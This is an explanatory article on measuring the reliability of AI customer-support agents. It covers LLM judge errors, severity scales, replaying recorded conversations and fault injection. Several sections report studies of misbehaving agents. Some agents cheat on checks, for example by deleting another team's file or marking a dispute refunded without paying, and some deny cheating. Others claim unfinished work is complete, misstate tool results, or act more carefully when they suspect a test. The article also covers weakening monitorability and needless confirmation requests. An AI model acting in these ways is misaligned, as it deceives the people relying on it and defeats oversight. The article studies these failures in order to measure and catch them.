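This judge makes bad agents look better and very good ones look worse. Its two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *m*), here 2.4%. If the judge is equally accurate on all classes, the agent will appear to fail on 1.6% of order-status questions instead of 1%, and on 30.5% of unusual requests instead of 50%.

Real judges can raise far more false alarms. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a model judge passed 15% to 28% of failed runs and rejected 25% to 40% of successful ones across three benchmarks. A judge that passed 28% of failed runs and rejected 25% of successful ones would report a 28% failure rate for the retailer's agent.

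The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.59 also magnifies the sampling error. Even if the retailer knows both error rates exactly, the standard error for 400 requests rises from 1.29 to 1.89 percentage points. The 400 judged runs then give about as much precision as 187 runs with a perfect check.

### Estimating the judge's errors

To estimate the two error rates, a person has to review some of the runs that the judge has scored, with the order database open. A random 100 of the 400 runs would include only about seven failures, and a true miss rate of 40% could easily come out as 14% or 71%. It works better to review all the runs that the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed:

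| Judge's verdict | Runs | Runs reviewed | Real failures found | Estimated failures among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 21 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| Success | 379 | 100 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 400 | 121 | 20 | 28.4 |

Each reviewed run in the second row represents 3.79 runs, so the three failures there count as 11.4. The miss rate is 11.4/28.4, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is about 1%. Without the scaling, the miss rate would wrongly come out as 3/20, or 15%.

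The table also gives the failure rate directly (28.4/400, or 7.1%), so the retailer needs the formula only for later runs that nobody reviews. The estimate still depends heavily on the three missed failures the reviewer found. It would be 5.2% with one and 9.9% with six. Its standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.35 if the reviewer had checked 121 random runs without the judge.

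Using human verdicts only to measure the judge's errors can give a less precise result than using the verdicts directly. If the retailer used 200 randomly chosen, human-reviewed runs to estimate the judge's two error rates, then had it score an unlimited number of further runs, the standard error would be 1.95 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 1.83 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough to improve on the human verdicts alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. They also provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the review. In their simulation, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

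With very few reviewed runs, the formula can give impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film dataset was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The judge's error rates may also change with the agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges mark biology answers from two models. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse their ranking. Suppose the retailer's vendor releases a new version that also fails 7.2% of the time but writes more persuasively, so the judge misses 60% of its failures. Correcting with the old error rates gives a failure rate of 4.8%, so the new version seems better. The retailer therefore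 needs to review some runs of every version.

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the best-looking runs that earlier human reviewers had labelled, and found that 8 of those labelled as successes were failures. In one, the agent was asked to find a picture of a desktop screenshot and chose a mobile one.

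### Why a second judge adds little

Human review is still needed when two judges agree, because both may miss the same failures. If each judge misses 40% of failures, both will miss only 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they miss the same ones. Judges that miss the same failures will also agree more often than independent judges would.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

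Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate in meaning. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. At the average correlation Kohli measured (0.39), both of the retailer's judges would miss the same 25% or so of failures. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels that used a single Qwen model.

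Two judges that read only the conversation can't see whether a payment went through, so querying the payment system would help more than adding a third judge.

### Severity

A wrong refund and a clumsy sentence should not count the same, so the retailer has to decide how serious a fault must be to make a run a failure. Here is one possible scale:

| Level | Example | Share of requests | Failure rate if this level and above count |
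|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clumsy or badly formatted reply | 12% | 19.2% |
| 2 | Customer has to write again | 5% | 7.2% |
| 3 | Wrong refund | 2.19% | 2.2% |
| 4 | Another customer's data disclosed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The agent's failure rate is 19.2%, 7.2% or 2.2%, depending on which levels of fault the retailer counts as failures, so a complete reliability claim has to define failure. The retailer should define the levels before the test, because anyone who classifies faults after seeing the results can move awkward cases down a level. It should also measure the judge's errors separately for each level. A judge that spots most clumsy sentences may still miss most wrong refunds, because a polite message can state the wrong amount and still read well.

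*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of how harmful agent failures are in practice. It collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, sorted by harm using a language model. The model classed 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people probably don't post about most small annoyances, so these shares can't replace a buyer's own count.

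### Handing over to a person

Suppose the agent completes 828 of 1,000 requests, fails 72, and passes 100 to a member of staff. The failure rate is 7.2% if a handover counts as a success, 17.2% if it counts as a failure, and 8.0% if the retailer leaves handovers out. Leaving them out makes an agent look more reliable if it hands over its hardest requests. *VeriCUA* shows the same effect in a judge that may decline to give a verdict. On one benchmark, the judge's accuracy was 88.7% on the 78% of runs it decided, but 79.5% on all runs.

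If every handover to an employee counts as a success, an agent that hands over every task gets a perfect score. If every handover counts as a failure, the agent scores better by guessing than by asking for help, even though a wrong guess about a disputed charge may do more harm than taking up a few minutes of an employee's time. Agents may already tend to guess. *MultiVerse* reports a test that withheld information a task required, and the agent did not ask the user for it in any of 100 attempts.

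Under a more useful rule, a handover counts as a success only if the retailer's policy requires a person, or if the agent lacked the permission or information to finish and passed on an accurate summary. Any other handover is a failure, though usually a less serious one than a wrong refund. The retailer should also report the handover rate, because that rate determines how many staff it still needs.

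### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent may also find a way to pass the check without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, if the retailer's check passes any dispute marked "refunded", an agent that can edit that field can pass without paying anyone.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest figure was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using,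 which a check of free space alone would have counted as a success.

These figures give each scenario equal weight, so they do not predict how often an agent would cheat on the retailer's requests. But the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so two agents with the same measured success rate could differ greatly in how much real work they do. Cheating also undermines the correction for judge errors, because the judge's miss rate, if estimated on an agent that fails openly, will be too low for one that disguises its failures.

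How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. A retailer whose agents share notes therefore can't assume they will cheat as rarely as a single agent tested alone.

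Asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough. All five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Searching the records of runs works better but can still miss cases. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched old agent tests for cheating, people confirmed every case it reported, but NIST warned that its tool could have missed others. An agent that notices it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use.

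*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The retailer could do this in its test system by letting the agent edit the "refunded" field directly, then comparing every entry with the payment records.

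## Replaying recorded use and reproducing its conditions

A test with representative tasks and an accurate success check can still give the wrong failure rate if its conditions differ from those in real use. The test database may be tidier than the real one, the payment service may never go down during the test, or the agent may detect that it is being tested and act more carefully. A buyer can remove some of these differences by running the new agent on recorded conversations from real use.

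### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT in a study from July 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used recorded conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its release. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
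2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real one as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

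The retailer could replay 400 messages from last month's log in the same way. The sample would already contain the right mix of requests and wordings, so the retailer wouldn't have to estimate how common each one is first.

Because the first step draws individual messages rather than whole conversations, the result is a rate per reply. GPT-5.4, for example, claimed to have finished work it had not done in about 0.26% of its replies. If replies were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 2.6% chance of containing at least one such claim.

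### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from prohibited sexual content to lying about the results of a web search. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing set of deliberately hard prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds.

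The simplest forecast is whether a rate will rise or fall. Among the comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts but the rate in real use changed each time. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

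The forecasts of the rates themselves were more mixed. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
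| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results accurately predicted a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but acts as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming the old rate would persist would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

Over all 20 kinds, that naive assumption did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was no better, and the median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about sudden changes, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

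Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the old rates correlate with the new ones almost as strongly (0.87) as the forecasts do (0.88).

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Usage was then the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. The environment accounted for most of the large errors. If the test environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The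 researchers suspect that their replays ran through different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

The retailer can run the same check before it tests anything new. It replays 400 of its own recorded requests with the current agent and compares the failure rate with the rate in real use. If the agent failed on 7.2% of these requests in use and fails on 3% in the replay, the test environment is probably too easy, and any failure rate forecast for a new agent will be too low as well.

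Changes in usage still matter. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the service, but the researchers think sampling only the most recent traffic would have improved their forecasts.

### What the study does not cover

The study forecasts misbehavior, but an honest reply can still fail to settle the dispute. A retailer that wants to forecast its success rate therefore has to replace the misbehavior graders with its own success check, and that check's mistakes carry over into the forecast. The retailer needs far fewer replays than OpenAI did, because its agent fails on one request in fourteen, while even the most common misbehavior in the study occurred in about one reply in 300.

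Each replay also covers only one reply. A dispute may take the agent ten steps, and a replay that starts at the customer's third message begins with whatever the old agent had already done. If the old agent had found the right order, the replay doesn't test whether the new one can find it. To continue past the first reply, the tester needs a way to produce the customer's next message, usually a simulated user with the weaknesses described earlier. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were studying misbehavior in chats.

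All the researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't see the conversations. The study covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business customers, file attachments and requests sent through other companies' software, which is how a retailer's agent would normally reach the model.

The team registered its hypotheses publicly and reported the one that failed. It registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and improved them in April, after the release but before it had looked at the outcomes. It then found two errors in the comparison figures that had both favored its own method. After the corrections, its rate estimates were still better than those from the hard prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the team no longer counts this result as confirmation because it had seen the outcomes before making the corrections.

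Only one test has shown that the search can find new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that the search would have caught it before release. The search will usually miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### Replaying an agent's tools

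A tester can replay a chat from its text alone, but an agent also calls tools, whose replies depend on the state of the world outside the conversation. Suppose a shopper disputed a charge in March and received a refund. If the retailer replays that conversation in November against the live order database, the new agent will find the refund already paid and have nothing to do. If it has permission to issue refunds, it might pay a second one.

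OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. Rebuilding everything the agent could have touched is often impossible, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four aids. The last column shows what a retailer might use instead:

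| Aid | For the coding agent | For a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Recorded replies, reused when the new agent makes the same call | What the order database returned in March |
| The state at the time | A copy of the code as it stood, in which commands can run | That night's backup of the order database |
| Calls from other sessions | A searchable collection of past calls and replies | Typical replies from the payment service |
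| Read-only access | Network services that the simulator can consult but not change | The carrier's parcel tracking |

To measure realism, a model was shown the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It would pick a perfect simulation 50% of the time. It picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of comparisons at first and in 49.5% with all four aids.

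The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so the 49.5% shows only that one model could not tell simulated from real, not that the simulated replies were correct. A simulator could give the retailer's agent a refund approval limit of €50 when the real limit is €100. The reply would look plausible, but the agent would hand over disputes it should have settled. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions provides better evidence, because it misbehaved about as often in the replays as it had in the original sessions.

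The recorded session is also less useful if the new agent takes a different path, for instance by searching for an order by email address where the old agent used the order number. The retailer should run the real tool on a copy of the data when it can, and simulate only the services it can't copy.

### Public conversations as a substitute

A buyer or researcher without access to private logs can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had three of the GPT-5 models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies missed the rates in real use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

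If errors of that size applied to the retailer's 7.2%, a forecast from the private data would be about 4.1% if it was too low or 12.6% if it was too high. A forecast from WildChat would be about 3.0% or 17.6%. WildChat was also somewhat useful for ranking models, since forecasts from it correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

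Some of the graders rely on a model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. Without that reasoning, the average WildChat error for deceptive behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. It also records chats rather than agents at work, so the study provides no evidence that a public dataset could predict how a support agent handles refunds.

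### When the agent recognises the test

If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low no matter how many tasks the tester runs. Suppose the retailer's agent double-checks disputed charges only under test, and so fails on 12% of them there but 20% in real use. Its measured total failure rate would be 6.0%, while the real rate would be 7.2%.

Models can recognise standard tests. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people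 trying out the model or doing school assignments.

These figures show what a model can detect when asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested much less often when nobody asked. It stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure of test recognition, which is one of the best arguments for replay.

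Newer models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

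According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Testers who look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more of them in future. Graders that read the reasoning to detect deception, as OpenAI's do, have the same weakness.

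It is less clear how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one of Anthropic's newest models. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

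Anthropic's reviewers concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of the company's automated behavior audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

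*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures test recognition by showing a model a mix of test runs and real ones and asking which are which. The retailer can do the same with its own records. If the model picks out the tests easily, the cause may be a customer called "Test User" or an order database with only twelve orders.

The retailer can also use peralice's method and run the same requests with and without a line announcing a test. A difference would mean that the agent's behavior depends on whether it detects a test. If there is no difference, the agent may be consistent, or it may have detected the test without the extra line.

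### Injecting faults

Replaying recorded use when every system is working also fails to test how an agent handles failures. Engineers have long tested software by deliberately causing faults. Netflix, for example, shut down parts of its own running service to see whether the rest would keep working. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) applies this method to agents.

The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program between the agent and its tools disrupts a preset share of the calls, 17.5% at the medium setting. Half of the disruptions are timeouts and refusals for too many requests, and the other half are incomplete replies, changed data formats and out-of-date information. Separately, the benchmark can reword a request by replacing words with synonyms, changing the order, or adding irrelevant details and corrections.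 A program then checks whether the task ended in the right state, for example with the cheapest flight booked for the right passenger.

Gupta tested two agent designs across 1,280 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. With Gemini, the agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the strongest rewording. When tested with one kind of fault at a time, the agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies and 75 with refused requests.

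Gupta concludes that refused requests do the most harm, but a gap of four runs could easily be due to chance, especially with only 20 different tasks. The simpler of the two designs recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, while the other, which reflects on its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52.

Gupta also advises readers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70% to 80% of the time in production. The experiments can't support that figure because their fault rates are presets, not measurements from any company's logs. If the retailer's agent makes six tool calls per dispute and 17.5% of calls fail, 68% of disputes will involve at least one fault. If the retailer's log shows that 0.5% of calls fail, only 3% of disputes will. If encountering a fault raises the agent's chance of failing a dispute by 20 points, faults would add about 14 points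 to its failure rate on disputes in the first case and 0.6 points in the second.

The timing of faults matters too. In *ReliabilityBench*, each call has an independent chance of being disrupted, so a second or third attempt usually works. Even at the medium setting, three attempts in a row would all hit a fault only about once in 190 times. But when a real payment service goes down for an hour, every attempt by every customer fails. The retailer can reproduce this by replaying the pattern of errors from an actual outage.

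A timeout in the benchmark is also harmless, because the program returns an error message without carrying out the call, so the agent can safely try again. But a real payment service may send the money and then fail to confirm it, and an agent that tries again will refund the customer twice. The retailer should include this kind of timeout in its tests and have the success check count the payments.

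Once the retailer knows the fault rate from the log, it can inject faults as often as it likes and weight the results by that rate, as with any rare class of task. Suppose the agent fails on 20% of disputes when the payment service works, and on 30 of 50 test disputes (60%) during a simulated outage. If the log shows that outages affect 1% of disputes, the overall failure rate is 20.4%. Without a log, the retailer would not know whether outages affect 0.1% or 10% of disputes, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 20.04% to 24%.

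## Estimating reliability while the agent is still being changed

A replay or a random sample measures one fixed version of an agent. During development, though, the vendor finds a failure, edits a prompt or a tool, and keeps testing, so a thousand test results may come from a dozen versions. Pooling the results averages the failure rates of all those versions, but the buyer will use only the last one.

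Suppose the retailer's agent fails on 7.2% of the first 500 representative requests. The vendor then edits the prompt, which halves the failure rate on disputed charges, and tests the agent on 500 more. The new version fails on 5.7% of these, but pooling all 1,000 requests gives 6.45%, which is too high. If the edit also raises the failure rate on simple returns from 4% to 12%, the new version fails on 8.1%, and the pooled figure of 7.65% is too low.

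Reliability growth models use the timing of failures during testing to estimate the failure rate when testing ends. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, explained why repairs make this difficult. An attempted repair may fail or introduce a new fault. Even after a perfect repair, nobody knows how much it helped, because nobody knows how often the fault would have caused failures.

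### Four growth models

The best-known models differ in how the failure rate falls. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of tasks tested so far, although the original models mostly used running time.

| Model | Expected failures by task *t* | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda (1972) | *N*(1 − e^(−φ*t*)) | φ(*N* − *i*) after *i* repairs |
| Goel–Okumoto (1979) | *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) | *ab*e^(−*bt*) |
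| Musa–Okumoto (1984) | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*) | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θ*t*) |
| Duane/Crow (1964, 1974) | λ*t*^β | λβ*t*^(β − 1) |

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every failure leads to a perfect repair. Each repair then lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Adams's IBM data contradict the assumption of equal rates, since some faults caused failures a thousand times as often as others. Faults that cause failures more often tend to show up first, so early repairs should help more than later ones. Littlewood's model allows for this by making the reductions smaller as repairs go on, as *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) explains.

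Goel–Okumoto has almost the same curve, but models failures as a Poisson process with a changing rate, so the numbers of failures in separate stretches of testing are independent. Here *a* is the expected number of failures if testing went on forever, and *b* is how quickly faults show up. Musa–Okumoto has no limit on the total number of failures. Its failure rate falls by a constant percentage with each expected failure, rather than by a constant amount.

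The last model began with James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, who noticed that the cumulative failure rates of several machines followed a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1, so the model can also describe an agent that is getting worse.

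### Five failures in a thousand tasks

Suppose the vendor limits the agent to order-status questions, tests it on 1,000 random ones, and attempts a repair after every failure. The agent fails at tasks 20, 60, 140, 300 and 620, so the gap between failures doubles each time. For *n* failures in *T* tasks, the Crow model's estimate of β is

β = *n* / Σ ln(*T*/*tᵢ*) = 5 / (3.91 + 2.81 + 1.97 + 1.20 + 0.48) = 0.48

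The current failure rate is *n*β/*T*, or 5 × 0.48 / 1,000 = 0.24% per task. That is about half the 0.5% average over the whole test.

With only five failures, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.16 to 0.99, which barely excludes 1, the value for a constant failure rate. The 90% interval for the current failure rate runs from 0.05% to 0.68%, which includes the overall average of 0.5%.

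The vendor could also ignore the model and use only the 380 tasks since the last repair, all of which succeeded. These tasks alone give an upper bound of 0.79% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The growth model's bound at the same confidence is 0.68%, so its assumptions about the first 620 tasks and the repairs lower the bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The choice of model matters far more. These are the best-fitting estimates from the same five failures:

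| Model | Failure rate after 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| No growth | 0.50% |
| Duane/Crow | 0.24% |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.15% |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.035% |
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0% |

The Jelinski–Moranda model fits best with exactly five faults, all now repaired, which would leave the agent with none. The data aren't enough to determine which model is right. The five failures are only about twice as probable under the Goel–Okumoto curve as under the Crow curve, although the two curves' failure rates differ by a factor of seven.

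### Checking the predictions

A tester can check a growth model by using it to forecast each failure from the ones before it. After the fourth failure, at task 300, the Jelinski–Moranda model would have fitted best with a total of four faults, leaving no further failures. The fifth failure, at task 620, would have refuted that. The Crow model, fitted to the same four failures, gives an even chance of another failure within 67 tasks and a 95% chance of one within 320. The fifth failure came 320 tasks after the fourth, so this forecast was too pessimistic.

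One forecast is little evidence of a model's accuracy, so testers combine many in a *u-plot*. Before each failure, the model gives a probability *F*(*x*) that the failure will come within *x* tasks. When the failure comes after *xᵢ* tasks, the tester records *uᵢ* = *F*(*xᵢ*), which was 0.95 in the example. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and plotting them in order gives a diagonal line. Too many low values mean failures are coming sooner than forecast and the model is too optimistic. The tester can then *recalibrate* it. For instance, if 30% of past values were below 0.1, the tester treats the model's next "10%" as 30%.

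A model can pass this check by being too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later. The *prequential likelihood* helps to catch this. It is the product of the probability densities that the model gave, in advance, to each gap that then occurred:

PL = Π *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*)

If the ratio of one model's product to another's keeps rising, the first model is forecasting better. In the example, Jelinski–Moranda's product falls to zero at task 620 because the probability of a fifth failure was zero under that model.

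Littlewood concluded that no growth model is always accurate, but that with such checks and recalibration, engineers can usually get accurate figures for a particular program and know that the figures can be trusted. This applies only to modest reliability levels, and the checks need many more failures than the five in the example.

Extrapolating beyond the data is a separate risk. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM program. The curve gets steeper throughout those 14 days, meaning that failures arrive faster and faster. When extended to 21 days, it starts to level off at about day 14.6, just after the data end. This levelling off comes from the formula, and the data do not establish that it would happen.

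Self-driving cars are the closest tested case to an agent whose vendor keeps updating it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to counts of disengagements, when a human driver took over, from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. Waymo updated its software during that period. They thought the models could be valuable for planning tests if they were checked for accuracy and recalibrated. A later paper on the same data, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), warned against inferring safety from such trends, partly because human supervision changes as the cars improve.

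*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed 479 disengagements by four companies' self-driving cars in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent failures would produce, and after a correction for this, the decline could easily have been chance. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still unlikely to be chance after the correction.

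### What happened to defence systems

US military systems go through developmental testing, where engineers look for failures and repair them, and then operational testing under realistic conditions with typical military users. Between 2006 and 2011, the Pentagon's test office reported to Congress on 52 major systems. Half missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015).

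The Council found that systems were often not reliable enough in operational testing, and generally traced this to shortfalls in the earliest developmental tests. It recommended building in reliability at the design stage rather than raising a low starting level through long testing. Many systems may have started too far below their targets, so these results don't prove that the growth models were wrong. But the Council also noted that growth models assume constant operating conditions, which military tests did not always provide. The reliability requirement in a contract may differ from the military's own partly because failure rates differ between the laboratory and the field.

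A vendor's growth curve can have the same problem. Suppose the vendor first tests the retailer's agent on the suite with equal numbers of tasks from the four classes, where it fails 19% of the time, and later switches to requests in their real proportions. The failure rate falls to 7.2%, so the curve shows growth even if nobody has changed the agent.

### When a repair breaks something else

Reliability growth models usually assume that repairs never raise the failure rate. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined this assumption in the records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents rewrite their own code after a failure. In tests on about 58 software tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the system evaluated each version only once.

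The edits were no better at fixing the failures that prompted them than at fixing other failures. Across 145 edits, the new version succeeded 8.3% of the time on the task that prompted the edit and 11.6% of the time on the other tasks the old version had failed. In one experiment, every working edit replaced the previous version, and the score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 attempts. The main experiment reached 50%, but it tested many versions and tended to build on the better ones. Simulated edits that had no effect on average produced about the same result, because selecting the better ones was enough to raise the score.

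He also ran an experiment that shows the risk of judging a repair by the case that prompted it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing one of its wrong answers and the correct one. The revised instructions fixed that answer 52% of the time and other wrong answers 27% of the time. But they lowered the total score by 19 percentage points on average, because they fixed about 10 of 37 wrong answers and broke about 44 of 143 correct ones. Over half of the broken answers ran out of space or had the wrong format, and most revisions had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. In a second study, where the model could not edit that line, the average loss was no more than one percentage point.

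The damage can be greater when developers tune an agent for a different kind of work. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) automatically tuned agents' harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). After tuning on 50 bug-repair tasks, one agent solved 94% of them. After five more rounds of tuning, this time for adding new features, it solved 32% of the original tasks. When the later tuning was for writing tests, agents became almost unable to repair bugs. Across all the experiments, 87% of the newly failed tasks involved checks or reminders that suited only the new job, such as a rule that the agent could submit only test files.

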